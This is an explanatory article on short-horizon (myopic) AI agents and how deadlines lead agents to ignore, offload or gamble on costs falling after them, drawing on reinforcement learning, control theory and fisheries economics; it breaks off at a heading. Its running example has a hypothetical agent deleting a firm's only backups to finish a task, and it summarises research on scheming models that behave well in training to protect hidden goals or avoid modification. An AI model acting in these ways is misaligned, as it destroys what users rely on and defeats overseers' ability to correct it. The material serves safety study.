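# Short-horizon AI agents and the costs they leave after the deadline

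## Horizons, deadlines and episodes

A short-horizon agent is an AI system that acts to achieve a goal and gives no weight to anything that happens after a near deadline. Researchers also call such an agent myopic. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. AI safety researchers discuss short horizons both as a worry and as a proposed precaution.

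Suppose an agent looks after a small firm's server. At noon the manager tells it to have a new website working by 5 p.m. At 4 p.m. the installation keeps failing because the disk is full. The largest folder holds the firm's only backups. The agent deletes them, the installation succeeds, and the site is working by 4:50. Nobody notices the loss until the firm needs a backup. The agent carried out its instruction in full, but safety researchers would call the deletion a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not call for.

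Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual terms for such a case. The agent acts on an environment, here the server. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action given what it currently knows. Its reward is a number that measures the value of taking an action in a given situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A cost is a negative reward. The overseer is the person or system that judges the actions and supplies the reward.

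The agent's horizon is how far ahead consequences count in its choices, and a deadline is a moment after which nothing counts toward its objective. The manager's "5 p.m." need not be a deadline in that sense. Presumably the manager named the hour only to say when the work was due, and also wants the site to run tomorrow on a server with its backups intact. Problems arise if the agent's objective ends at 5 p.m.

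### Cutting the future off, and discounting it

There are two common ways to make the future count for less. The gradual one uses a discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, the agent tries to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In Murphy's example with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent slightly prefers to be quick. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls that agent completely myopic. γ can also be read as a guess at the chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.95 behaves as if each step had a 5 percent chance of being the last, so it looks ahead roughly 20 steps.

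The abrupt way is a deadline at some step T, where the sum just stops:

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Discounting is unnecessary here because a sum of finitely many bounded rewards cannot be infinite, although programmers often discount anyway. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two sums and note that under the second, the agent's objective "does not go beyond the time limit".

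Suppose two agents can each take a shortcut that gains 2 points now and does 10 points of damage some steps later. One agent has a deadline at step 5 and no discounting, while the other has no deadline and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Step at which the damage falls | Weight for the agent with the deadline | Weight for the discounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.9 |
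| 50 | 0 | 0.05 |

The agent with the deadline counts damage in full through step 5, so it is the more careful of the two when the damage arrives by then. If the damage arrives at step 6 or later, this agent takes the shortcut. The discounting agent refuses the shortcut unless the damage is at least 16 steps away, where it weighs less than the 2 points to be gained. A large enough harm can offset discounting. If the damage is 1,000 points instead of 10, the discounting agent refuses the shortcut even when the damage is 50 steps away, because it still weighs about 5 points. The agent with the deadline still takes the shortcut, because it ignores any damage after step 5, however large.

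### Foresight, concern and stamina

Discussions of such agents tend to run together four lengths of time: how far ahead an agent can predict, how far ahead it cares, how long its training episodes last, and how long a task it can complete. The horizon is how far ahead it cares. ("Care" implies no feeling here. An agent cares about an outcome if the outcome makes a difference to what it chooses.)

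The agent in the website example could foresee a harm and still give it no weight. It may know that firms lose disks and need backups, and it might give the manager a fair estimate of the odds if asked. But if nothing after 5 p.m. counts, that forecast has no bearing on its choice. A different agent might give next year full weight and still delete the folder because it failed to foresee that anyone would want it. The firm loses its backups either way, but a warning about disk failures would help only with the second agent.

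Researchers can roughly measure a model's concern for the future by offering it choices between money now and money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared $1,000 now with various sums delayed by 1 to 60 months, and found the sum that the model treated as equal to the $1,000 at each delay. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o were close to a hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, so distant rewards keep more of their value than they would under a constant discount factor. Human choices tend to follow the same shape.

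Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared models with people on a standard questionnaire and found the models more patient. The human discount rate was about 0.013, which under the usual hyperbolic formula means that a reward loses half its value after about 77 days. The models' rates were below 0.005, so a reward would take more than 200 days to lose half its value. However, the models' preference was unstable across contexts, and all the choices were about hypothetical money. A model that is patient in these choices may still ignore later consequences when it carries out a real task, such as clearing a disk.

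The same researchers also tested whether models can use a stated deadline. Each model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for a person who needed the money within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, picked the larger sum 47 to 53 percent of the time, and its answers followed the order of the options. When the question had no deadline, its preference between sooner and later stayed the same when the order changed, so a model can be consistent in how patient it is and still reason very poorly about deadlines.

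The length of task an agent can complete is a separate matter, though it is also called a "time horizon". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a running table of these horizons, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. For GPT-5 the figure was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the task rather than the time the AI spends, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

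These figures don't measure whether the agent gives weight to what happens after the task ends. An agent may competently plan and finish a full day's work while giving no weight to the next day.

### What training on short episodes produces

An episode is the stretch of activity over which a learning system is scored in training. It might be one game of chess or one conversation with a user, after which everything resets. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By that definition, one transcript can contain two episodes if a model does a piece of work and then gets a separate reward for checking it, and many transcripts can belong to one episode if a single score covers them all.

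An agent trained on ten-minute episodes does not necessarily have a ten-minute horizon, and sometimes engineers do not want it to. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot could see how much time remained, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, when falling no longer lost it any reward. When the limit was there only to make training easier, the researchers added to the score an estimate of the reward that would have followed if the run had continued. Trained this way on episodes of 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

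In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers cases where nobody plans for a model to take a longer view. These cases first require a more precise definition of an episode. Carlsmith separates the "intuitive episode", which is whatever natural-looking unit the developers have decided to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode". For a model acting at a moment t1, the incentivized episode is "the temporal unit after t1 that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing". It reaches as far as the consequences that can affect how training adjusts the model. No adjustment made during a training run can depend on anything that happens after the run, so if a run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, though it may well be much shorter.

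The two kinds of episode can differ without anyone noticing. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode and score it separately, so the agent should learn to take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), agents trained by a common method called policy gradients did so. But some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, ended up giving almost 90 percent of the time. The likely reason is that an agent that gave yesterday tends to receive 10 points today, and if it gives again, those points raise its estimate of the reward from giving today. The developers would have wrongly believed that they were training for one day at a time.

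Even if the developers have the length right, the incentivized episode describes only the pressure that training applies, not what the model ends up pursuing. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and holds that the training may produce the cognition but is not sufficient for it. It also uses "reward" for what the agent is given in training and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximize, and the two need not match. (The essay describes a myopic agent as having a "discount rate of zero", meaning a discount factor of 0. To an economist, a discount rate of zero would mean no discounting.)

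Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins and score it by how many it has after ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within the ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. Carlsmith points out that both goals could earn the same score. He expects the longer goal mainly because goals do not come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes for a maths problem may learn the goal of solving it, and that goal need not lapse when the five minutes are up.

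But training gives the longer goal no direct support and penalizes it whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century, it scores badly, and training pushes against the longer goal. Developers can also deliberately offer the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train against accepting. Carlsmith warns that this works less well on a model that already understands it is in training, because the model could decline the offer to keep its longer goal.

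The protection the penalty gives depends on how often the short and long goals require different actions during training. If a developer inspects websites only at 5 p.m., an agent that wants the site to run for years will get the same scores as one that doesn't care what happens after the inspection. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a related ambiguity, in which a model may pursue its grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. An overseer can't determine the model's motive from good scores alone.

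It is also unclear how a model would measure time. Carlsmith defines an episode in calendar time, but a model may have learned in training to work within a budget of 100 clicks or a certain number of words, and a user can leave a conversation for a week between messages. A limit of 100 clicks therefore doesn't correspond to any particular calendar time. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that a model's goals will extend past the episode.

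Some developers will want agents with horizons longer than their training episodes. A developer who wants an agent to raise a company's yearly profit doesn't have time to train it on thousands of year-long episodes. Carlsmith expects that developers may instead reward short stretches of work according to whether they seem likely to raise profit over the year. If this succeeds, the agent's horizon will be far longer than any episode it trained on. The length of an agent's episodes is therefore only one piece of evidence about its real horizon.

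Suppose, though, that the website agent really is myopic, meaning that nothing after 5 p.m. counts in its choices. It then has no reason of its own to spare the backups, or anything else whose loss will hurt the firm after that time. It also has less reason for power-seeking, which means gaining resources, access or options because they help with many later aims.

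## Why the state left at the deadline is worth nothing to the agent

The website agent neglects the backups because it maximizes the sum of its rewards up to 5 p.m., and that sum has no term for the condition of the server afterward.

### Reasoning backward from the last step

Take an agent with a deadline at step T and no discounting. At step t the earlier rewards are already settled, so the agent can affect only the rest of the sum, its finite-horizon return:

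r_t + … + r_T

To find the best plan, start at the deadline and work back, a method called backward induction. Let V(s, k) be the most the agent can still earn when the world is in state s and k steps remain. With one step left, only one reward remains:

V(s, 1) = the largest r(s, a) over all actions a

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The state that the action leaves behind does not appear in the formula. Suppose the agent can finish neatly for a reward of 10, or finish in a way that wrecks the server for a reward of 10.01. It will wreck the server, however bad the damage is. It also has no reason to clean up, so if restoring a deleted folder at the last step reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent will leave the folder deleted.

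At earlier steps the next state, s′, does count:

V(s, k) = the largest r(s, a) + V(s′, k − 1) over all actions a

The agent protects the server only as far as a working server helps it earn rewards that are still to come. With ten steps left, the server can help with the last nine rewards, and with two left, only with the final one. After the last step there are no more rewards, so the state of the server at the deadline is worth nothing to the agent.

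The two formulas together amount to setting V(s, 0) = 0 for every state s. A designer can replace that zero with a terminal value, which is the worth the objective assigns to the state of the world at the deadline. If the terminal value of a wrecked server is 5 points lower than that of an intact one, an extra 0.01 points no longer justifies the damage. (The zero also applies to any power the agent holds at the deadline, which is why some researchers want to keep it.)

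In some settings the neglect extends back to the first step. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of cooperation among language-model agents, proves this for a repeated donation game, in which a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another player. In the last round a self-interested donor refuses, because helping brings nothing back. Since the last donor will refuse in any case, helping in the round before cannot earn a favour either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation fails because the only benefit to the donor was how others might respond later. A server, by contrast, is useful in itself, so the agent still has reason to look after it until shortly before the deadline.

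### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues give a small example, which they call the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every later step there gives a reward of −1. The table shows the total reward for each choice with a deadline after five steps, and what it would be if the penalties continued for ten more steps.

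| Step at which the agent jumps | Total at the deadline | Total ten steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −13 |
| 2 | −2 | −12 |
| 3 | −1 | −11 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | +1 | −9 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best plan is to wait four steps and jump on the fifth. At step 4 it could jump and break even, but waiting one more step gains a point. It avoids the trap as long as it would incur the penalties itself, then enters when the first penalty falls after the deadline. Anyone who has to continue from the trap for ten more steps loses 9 points, and would have lost nothing if the agent had stayed in A.

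A simulated one-legged robot, known as the hopper, learned to throw itself forward at the time limit, but only when it could see how much time was left. The dive added a little distance, but if the simulation had continued, the robot would have fallen over and ended the run.

### A stock with no salvage value

Economists and engineers study the same problem in optimal control theory, which deals with how best to steer a system that changes over time. They track the shadow price of a stock, which is how much one extra unit would raise the total that the planner is trying to maximize. *End points and transversality conditions* (Woodward, 2024) derives that if the end date is fixed and the final stock can take any value, the shadow price at the end must be zero. If leaving an extra unit would still raise the total, a plan that left more would be better.

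Woodward uses "salvage value" for whatever the stock is worth to the planner after the end date, such as the price of a car when its owner has finished with it. When there is a salvage value, the shadow price at the end must equal the salvage value of one more unit. The rules for earlier moments keep the same form but may lead to different actions, because the planner is working toward a different final price.

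A contract can also fix the final state directly. In Woodward's example, a driver rents a car for three days and must return it with 5 gallons in the tank. This condition gives the driver a reason to leave 5 gallons, but no reason to leave 6 or to spare the clutch.

Suppose an agent manages 100 tonnes of fish, the stock grows by 10 percent between harvests, and only the next three harvests count. The best plan is then to skip the first two harvests, let the stock reach 121 tonnes, and take all of it at the third. A sustainable plan takes about 9.1 tonnes at each harvest, and the remaining 90.9 tonnes grow back to 100 before the next one. This plan yields about 27 tonnes over three harvests and leaves a stock that will return to 100 tonnes, but the agent counts only the 27. It therefore prefers the first plan, which yields 121. If harvests continued, the sustainable plan would have yielded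 more by the fourteenth, with 127 tonnes caught and the stock still growing back to 100 tonnes after each harvest.

A small salvage value would not protect the fish in this example. If the agent values each tonne caught at 1 and each tonne left after the third harvest at 0.9, it still takes everything, but at 1.1 it takes nothing. The switch is abrupt because both values are proportional to the number of tonnes. If the price fell as the catch grew, the agent would leave gradually more fish as the salvage value rose.

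Regulators often grant fishing rights for a fixed term. *Natural resource use with limited-tenure property rights* (Costello and Kaffine, 2008) models a holder whose profit is proportional to the catch. If the holder has no chance of renewal and is patient enough to wait at all, the best plan is to harvest exactly as a permanent owner would until the last period, and then strip the stock. The regulator can prevent this by offering a good enough chance of renewal to holders who leave a set amount of fish. The remaining stock is then worth something to the holder, much as if it had a salvage value.

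The more slowly the animals grow, the higher the chance of renewal a holder needs to conserve them. For a 20-year term and a yearly discount factor of 0.97, Costello and Kaffine calculate that the chance must be at least 31 percent for spiny lobster and 82 percent for abalone, which grow far more slowly. In Baja California, Mexico, the same fishing cooperatives held both species under the same 20-year terms. Lobster catches stayed high while legal abalone catches fell. This matches the theory only loosely, and the two fisheries differ in many ways besides growth. In the model, if regulators demand too large a remaining stock, the holder may give up on renewal and strip the fishery in the first term.

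### Careful conduct until near the end

The holder who fishes like a permanent owner until the last period follows a common pattern. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) surveys the mathematics of this pattern. In many problems, the best plans for different starting points and horizons all move toward the same steady state, stay near it for most of the time, and may leave it toward the end. The economist Robert Dorfman and colleagues named this the turnpike property in 1958, after the American word for a highway. On a long enough trip, it is best to drive to the highway, stay on it for most of the way, and turn off near the destination.

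The strongest common version puts a limit on how far the plan can be from the steady state at step t:

distance ≤ C × (ρ^t + ρ^(T−t))

C is a constant and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the plan proceeds, and the second grows as the deadline approaches. With ρ = 0.8 and a plan of 100 steps, the part in brackets is about 0.00003 at the halfway point, 0.1 with ten steps to go, 0.33 with five to go, and 1 at the end. The figures for the last ten steps would be the same in a plan of 1,000 steps, so a longer horizon lengthens the steady middle but does not remove the departure at the end.

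Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate this with a fishery whose highest sustainable fish density is 5. The best plan brings the density to 2.75, holds it there with a fishing rate of 2.25, and then raises the rate to the maximum of 5 near the end. During the steady stretch, one extra unit of fish density is worth about 1.27 to the planner. At the end it must be worth zero, because the objective gives the remaining fish no value. The plan leaves the steady state because of this drop in value.

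Not every problem has the turnpike property. The 100-tonne fish stock in the earlier example has no best steady level because it can grow without limit, and three harvests would be too few to show one anyway. But where the property holds, an agent may behave for the first nine tenths of its run just as a long-horizon agent would. Good behaviour in that stretch is therefore weak evidence that the agent gives any weight to what comes after the deadline.

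### Knowing the time, and having something to gain

An agent needs some idea of how much time is left to save the damage for the end. In the five-step Last Moment problem, an agent that cannot tell the steps apart does best never to jump, because it would usually jump too early and be penalized. Knowing the time matters less when the damage takes a long time to have an effect. A firm can go for months without needing its backups, so an agent can delete them at noon or at 4 p.m. without being penalized before its 5 p.m. deadline.

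Language models vary widely in how they respond to a known ending. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games in which betraying a cooperative partner yields more than cooperating. The sample prompt showed the model the total number of rounds and the history of play. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 percent of the time in the last round, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time by the end of such games. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, hardly cooperated in any round.

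Gemini 3 Pro appears to have planned its moves to make use of the deadline. The Claude result is harder to interpret. The model may have valued cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso notes that it may not have been inclined to reason backward from the last round.

Smaller models seem not to reason this way at all. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family, up to 32 billion parameters, in a game where four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Each player keeps more by paying nothing. The models paid more when the game had no fixed end, so the description of the game affected them. But they did not cut their payments in the final round, even when Teo told them which round it was.

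It also matters whether the deadline is set in turns or clock time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiating under a turn limit nearly always reached a deal. Under a clock-time limit, they often did much better if they were told at each turn how much time remained. A model might therefore exploit a limit of ten turns but overlook one of ten minutes. None of these games leaves lasting damage, so they test only whether a model can take advantage of a deadline, not whether it would damage a server just before one.

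The agent must also have something to gain from doing damage. If the disk had plenty of free space, the website agent would install the site and leave the backups alone. It would still place no value on the backups, but it would gain nothing by deleting them.

### Adding back the value of the last state

Some time limits exist only to make training easier. Pardo and colleagues warn that a common mistake is to let the learning method treat such a limit as a true ending, with no reward after it. This accidentally teaches the agent to neglect the future.

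*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a paper on a widely used reinforcement learning library, separates the two cases. "Termination" means the episode ended because of the state it reached, such as success or failure at the task, and the value of everything afterward is zero. "Truncation" means time ran out and the activity could have gone on. The paper's example is a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it is a truncation, training pushes the car to drive as though the race will continue, so it finishes more slowly and safely.

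The estimate that Pardo and colleagues added to the hopper's score is their remedy for truncated runs. They call it partial-episode bootstrapping, because the agent learns partly from its own predictions. If the cutoff is n steps away, the learning method works with

rewards up to the cutoff + γⁿ × estimated value of the last state

where γ is the discount factor. True endings, such as a fall, still get a later value of zero.

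In the Last Moment problem with γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the trap forever loses 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, for a total loss of 10. Jumping at the last step is now worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, while staying in A is worth 0, so the agent never jumps. If γ were below 0.5, it would jump at once, because the discounted penalties would add up to less than the reward of 1 for jumping. The repaired agent is an ordinary discounting agent that trains in short pieces, so it still neglects any consequence that its discount factor makes small.

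This repair kept the hopper going for a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In a fuller comparison with training episodes of 300 steps, the repaired method did far better than the standard one on both the hopper and a two-legged walker. It also did far better on a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. The training episodes for that task lasted 50 steps and the tests lasted 1,000.

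Later work supports the finding. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as standard practice for the family of learning methods it uses.

### Where the estimate comes from

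The repair depends on the quality of the estimate it adds. Pardo and colleagues point out that the agent must have explored enough for this estimate to be reliable. They recommend varying the starting state, because short runs that always begin in the same place may never reach many of the states that matter.

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) shows that when every step brings a penalty, setting the value after an ending to zero can teach an agent to fail early, because zero is better than carrying on. In one test, an agent had to balance a jointed pole while all its rewards were negative. It scored about 36 with the later value set to zero, about 61 when its own estimate was used at every ending, including failures, and about 6,020 with a deliberately low estimate. With a different learning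 algorithm, using the agent's own estimate gave a score of about 6,440, so the danger also depends on the method.

Overestimating the value of the final state causes a different problem. In a variant of their fishery, Faulwasser and Grüne gave the final stock a large value. The best plan again left the steady state near the end, but this time it had higher running costs because it finished with more fish. With a good estimate, a short horizon can work well. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* (2018) studies controllers that plan over a short stretch, carry out the first part, and plan again. For the class of problems it covers, this method controls the system efficiently if the value placed on the end of each stretch is close to the true later value.

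The hopper could learn such an estimate because it fell over many times within its training episodes. It could learn what usually follows when a body tips forward, and apply that when it is tipping forward at step 200. If every training episode for the website agent resets at 5 p.m. and the disks never fail before then, the agent never sees a loss from deleting the backups. The extra disk space may even make the next job easier, in which case the agent's estimate would favour a server without backups. Adding that estimate at the deadline would not protect the backups. The developers would need episodes long enough to include a disk failure, or a judgement from someone who knows what backups are for.

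## Ignoring a cost, moving it past the deadline, and gambling near the end

An agent that places no value on the final state may ignore a later cost, move a cost past the deadline, or gamble near the end. The resulting damage may look the same, but each behavior requires different measures to prevent it. An evaluator can tell them apart by comparing what the agent did with the best harmless way of doing the same job.

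Suppose the website agent needs 50 gigabytes of disk space, and the disk holds the backups and an equally large folder of temporary files. Deleting either folder takes a second and earns the full reward by 5 p.m. The agent may delete the backups just because they come first alphabetically. Their loss is then an ignored cost, because it plays no part in the choice and deleting the temporary files would have been equally good for the agent.

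Now suppose there are no temporary files. The harmless option is to copy the backups to another machine, which takes 40 minutes and reduces the agent's reward by 4 points. If the agent deletes the backups instead, it keeps the 4 points, and the firm later spends a week rebuilding its records. This is an offloaded cost, because the agent gains by moving the cost past the deadline, even though the cost grows.

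An agent gambles when it takes a risk whose harm would come after the deadline. At 4:50, for example, it could install an untested update that makes the site faster and earns 1 more point, but has a 5 percent chance of corrupting customers' orders overnight. If corrupted orders would lose the firm 100 points, the expected loss is 5 points, so the firm would refuse the update. The agent installs it because it counts only the 1 point earned before the deadline.

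Some of these cases need stronger remedies than others. A penalty of 0.01 points for deleting backups, or a rule to delete temporary files first, would settle the choice between the two folders. But the agent that saves 4 points by deleting the backups will still delete them if the penalty is below 4. With the update, a penalty for corrupted orders would come too late to matter to the agent, so the overseer has to penalize the risk itself by more than 1 point, before 5 p.m.

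The agent does not want the firm to suffer in any of these cases. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention to include the effects an agent desires and the useful means to them, but not accidental side effects. By that definition, the agent intends to free the disk space but not to cause the firm's later loss. The law also has a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. Neither notion distinguishes ignoring a cost from offloading it, because that distinction depends on what the agent would have lost by choosing the harmless option.

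### A point now for ten later

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode always does better by pressing, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if nobody pressed the button in the previous episode, and −9 instead of −10 if somebody did. After ten episodes, an agent that always presses has a total of −80, with another 10 points still to lose, while an agent that never presses has 0. An agent that also counts the next episode, at a discount, won't press if its discount factor per episode is above 0.1.

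The same calculation applies to postponing a repair. An agent can spend 1 point fixing a leak, or leave it and let whoever comes next spend 10.

The essay treats pressing the button as the desired behavior. Refraining means giving up reward now to get more later, and the essay uses this as a simple model of deception, in which an AI system behaves well in training for the sake of some later gain. Pressing is therefore reassuring about deception, even though it leaves a cost ten times as large as the agent's gain.

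An agent that refrains from pressing the button may still be short-sighted. It may believe that agents in other episodes reason exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends the episode with −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it ends with 0. In another version of the example, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that is unsure which step it is on will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past step 1,000. An agent might also refrain simply because its goal is not to press buttons.

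*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes Krueger and colleagues' game, in which an agent can give points to the next day's agent. An agent that cooperates in this way fails the paper's test of myopia, whatever its reason for cooperating.

### Losses larger than the agent's budget

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that stops counting losses at a certain size. The agent has a budget b, which rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the activity ends. The agent therefore counts a reward R as

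the larger of R and −b

An agent with a budget of 10 counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. The researchers call this limited liability, after the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The person who deployed the agent may still have to bear the other 90.

In the main example, an AI assistant talks to a user with limited patience, and the budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a very detailed one. The table shows the value of each action with one round left and a budget of 10.

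| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average, but the assistant gives the detailed one. It would prefer the moderate answer only if its budget were above 50, because it would then count enough of the possible loss of 100.

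When many rounds remain, the agent has reason to be careful, because losing the user means losing all the later rewards. The best plan still includes the risky answer at a low budget when the horizon is 100 rounds, but no longer does when it is 200.

A rough calculation shows why the switch comes so late. A successful detailed answer adds 10 to the budget, which would otherwise take ten rounds of asking for detail. Over those ten rounds, one successful detailed answer followed by nine moderate ones earns about 73 points, while asking earns only 10, so caution gives up about 63. But the detailed answer has a 5 percent chance of ending the conversation. At about 7 points a round, the expected loss is 35 points with 100 rounds left and 70 with 200, so it exceeds the 63 points given up by caution only in the longer conversation.

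How much risk an assistant takes when it is low on satisfaction depends on the number of rounds left. If it starts with 200 rounds and runs low near the end, it will choose the risky answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a low budget and little remaining time lead to risk-seeking in their model. A low budget with a long time remaining can instead make the agent too cautious, so that it keeps asking for detail when a moderate answer would do better on average.

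A larger penalty for the bad outcome does not help here, because an agent with a budget of 10 counts it as −10 whether the overseer sets it at −100 or −1,000. The researchers' remedy is to raise the reward for an outcome that the risky action cannot produce. Only asking for detail leads to the neutral outcome worth 1, so a bonus of more than 8 for that outcome makes asking the best choice in the last round. A bonus for satisfied users would not work the same way, because the detailed answer also produces satisfied users.

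This result assumes that the overseer can reward outcomes but not actions. If the overseer could penalize the assistant for every detailed answer, the penalty would reduce the reward in the 95 percent of cases that go well, and the budget would not cancel that reduction. For gambles, penalizing the assistant for taking the risk can therefore be more effective than waiting to punish the loss.

The researchers also gave several language models a simpler gamble. Each model had $1 and chose between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Running out of money ended the game. With three rounds to play and plenty of time to reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 all chose gold for the first round, but they all chose silver when there were ten rounds. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering,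 chose silver in both games. The three reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly.

Gold is the correct first choice in the three-round game, with an expected final sum of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. But the researchers present these results only as an illustration, and Gemini reached the right choice in the long game partly by faulty reasoning. It counted the full $10 loss in the last round, although in the short game it had limited the possible loss to the money it had. The prompts also told the models to maximize expected returns, and no debt remained for anyone else to pay.

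### Overtaking when time is short

An agent may also take more risks near a time limit even when it has no budget. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars task, the agent's car is behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit. At each step the agent can stay in the queue, with a 50 percent chance of moving forward one slot, or try to overtake. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance of moving the car forward one slot and a 10 percent chance of causing a collision, which ends the run. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

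When the car is one slot from the exit, its chances are as follows, if it makes the best choice at every later step:

| Steps left | Chance of reaching the exit if it waits now | Chance if it overtakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

With two steps left, the agent waits, since it can still overtake at the last step if the queue doesn't move. With one step left, it overtakes, because a collision is then no worse than still being in the queue when time runs out, which also earns no reward. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent given the time remaining learned to adjust its risks this way, while agents not given it learned a fixed pattern for each position.

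A penalty works here if it is large enough. At the last step, overtaking adds 30 percentage points to the chance of arriving but also adds a 10 percent chance of a crash, so a crash penalty of more than 3 points makes waiting better. The agent counts the whole penalty because the crash happens before the deadline and no budget limits the penalty.

Lack of time can also make an agent cautious. In another task from the same paper, an agent has three steps to reach one of two goals and loses a point for every move. If both goals are too far away, an agent that knows how much time is left stays where it is. It takes a risk near the deadline only if the risk can still bring a reward in time.

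### The horizon effect in chess

Early chess programs also chose moves that pushed losses out of view, but for a different reason. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) called this the horizon effect. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks ahead a limited number of moves and then estimates the value of the position. If a loss comes just after that point, the estimate may miss it.

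*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example in which White's bishop is about to be trapped. The program playing White looks three moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. If it first gives up a pawn, Black has to use a move to take it, and the loss of the bishop no longer appears within those three moves. The program therefore scores the bishop as saved. On its next turn the threat is still there, so it may give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from a winning position to a hopeless one.

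This resembles offloading, since the chess program delays a loss and increases the total. But the program's objective covers the whole game, including the loss of the bishop. If it searched far enough ahead to find that the bishop was lost anyway, it would keep the pawn. A short-horizon agent may predict the later loss perfectly and still gain by delaying it, because its deadline is fixed and losses after it don't count toward its objective. The chess program's search limit moves forward every turn, so the delayed loss eventually falls within it.

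The chess program needs better foresight, but better foresight would not change the website agent's choice. Some programmers extended the search by two moves along the line the program rated best, which exposed simple threats but missed those that took longer to carry out. Berliner argued that moving the search limit did not adequately fix the problem. His own program used the same rules in its main search as in the extra analysis that checks whether a position is stable.

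### Hard cases

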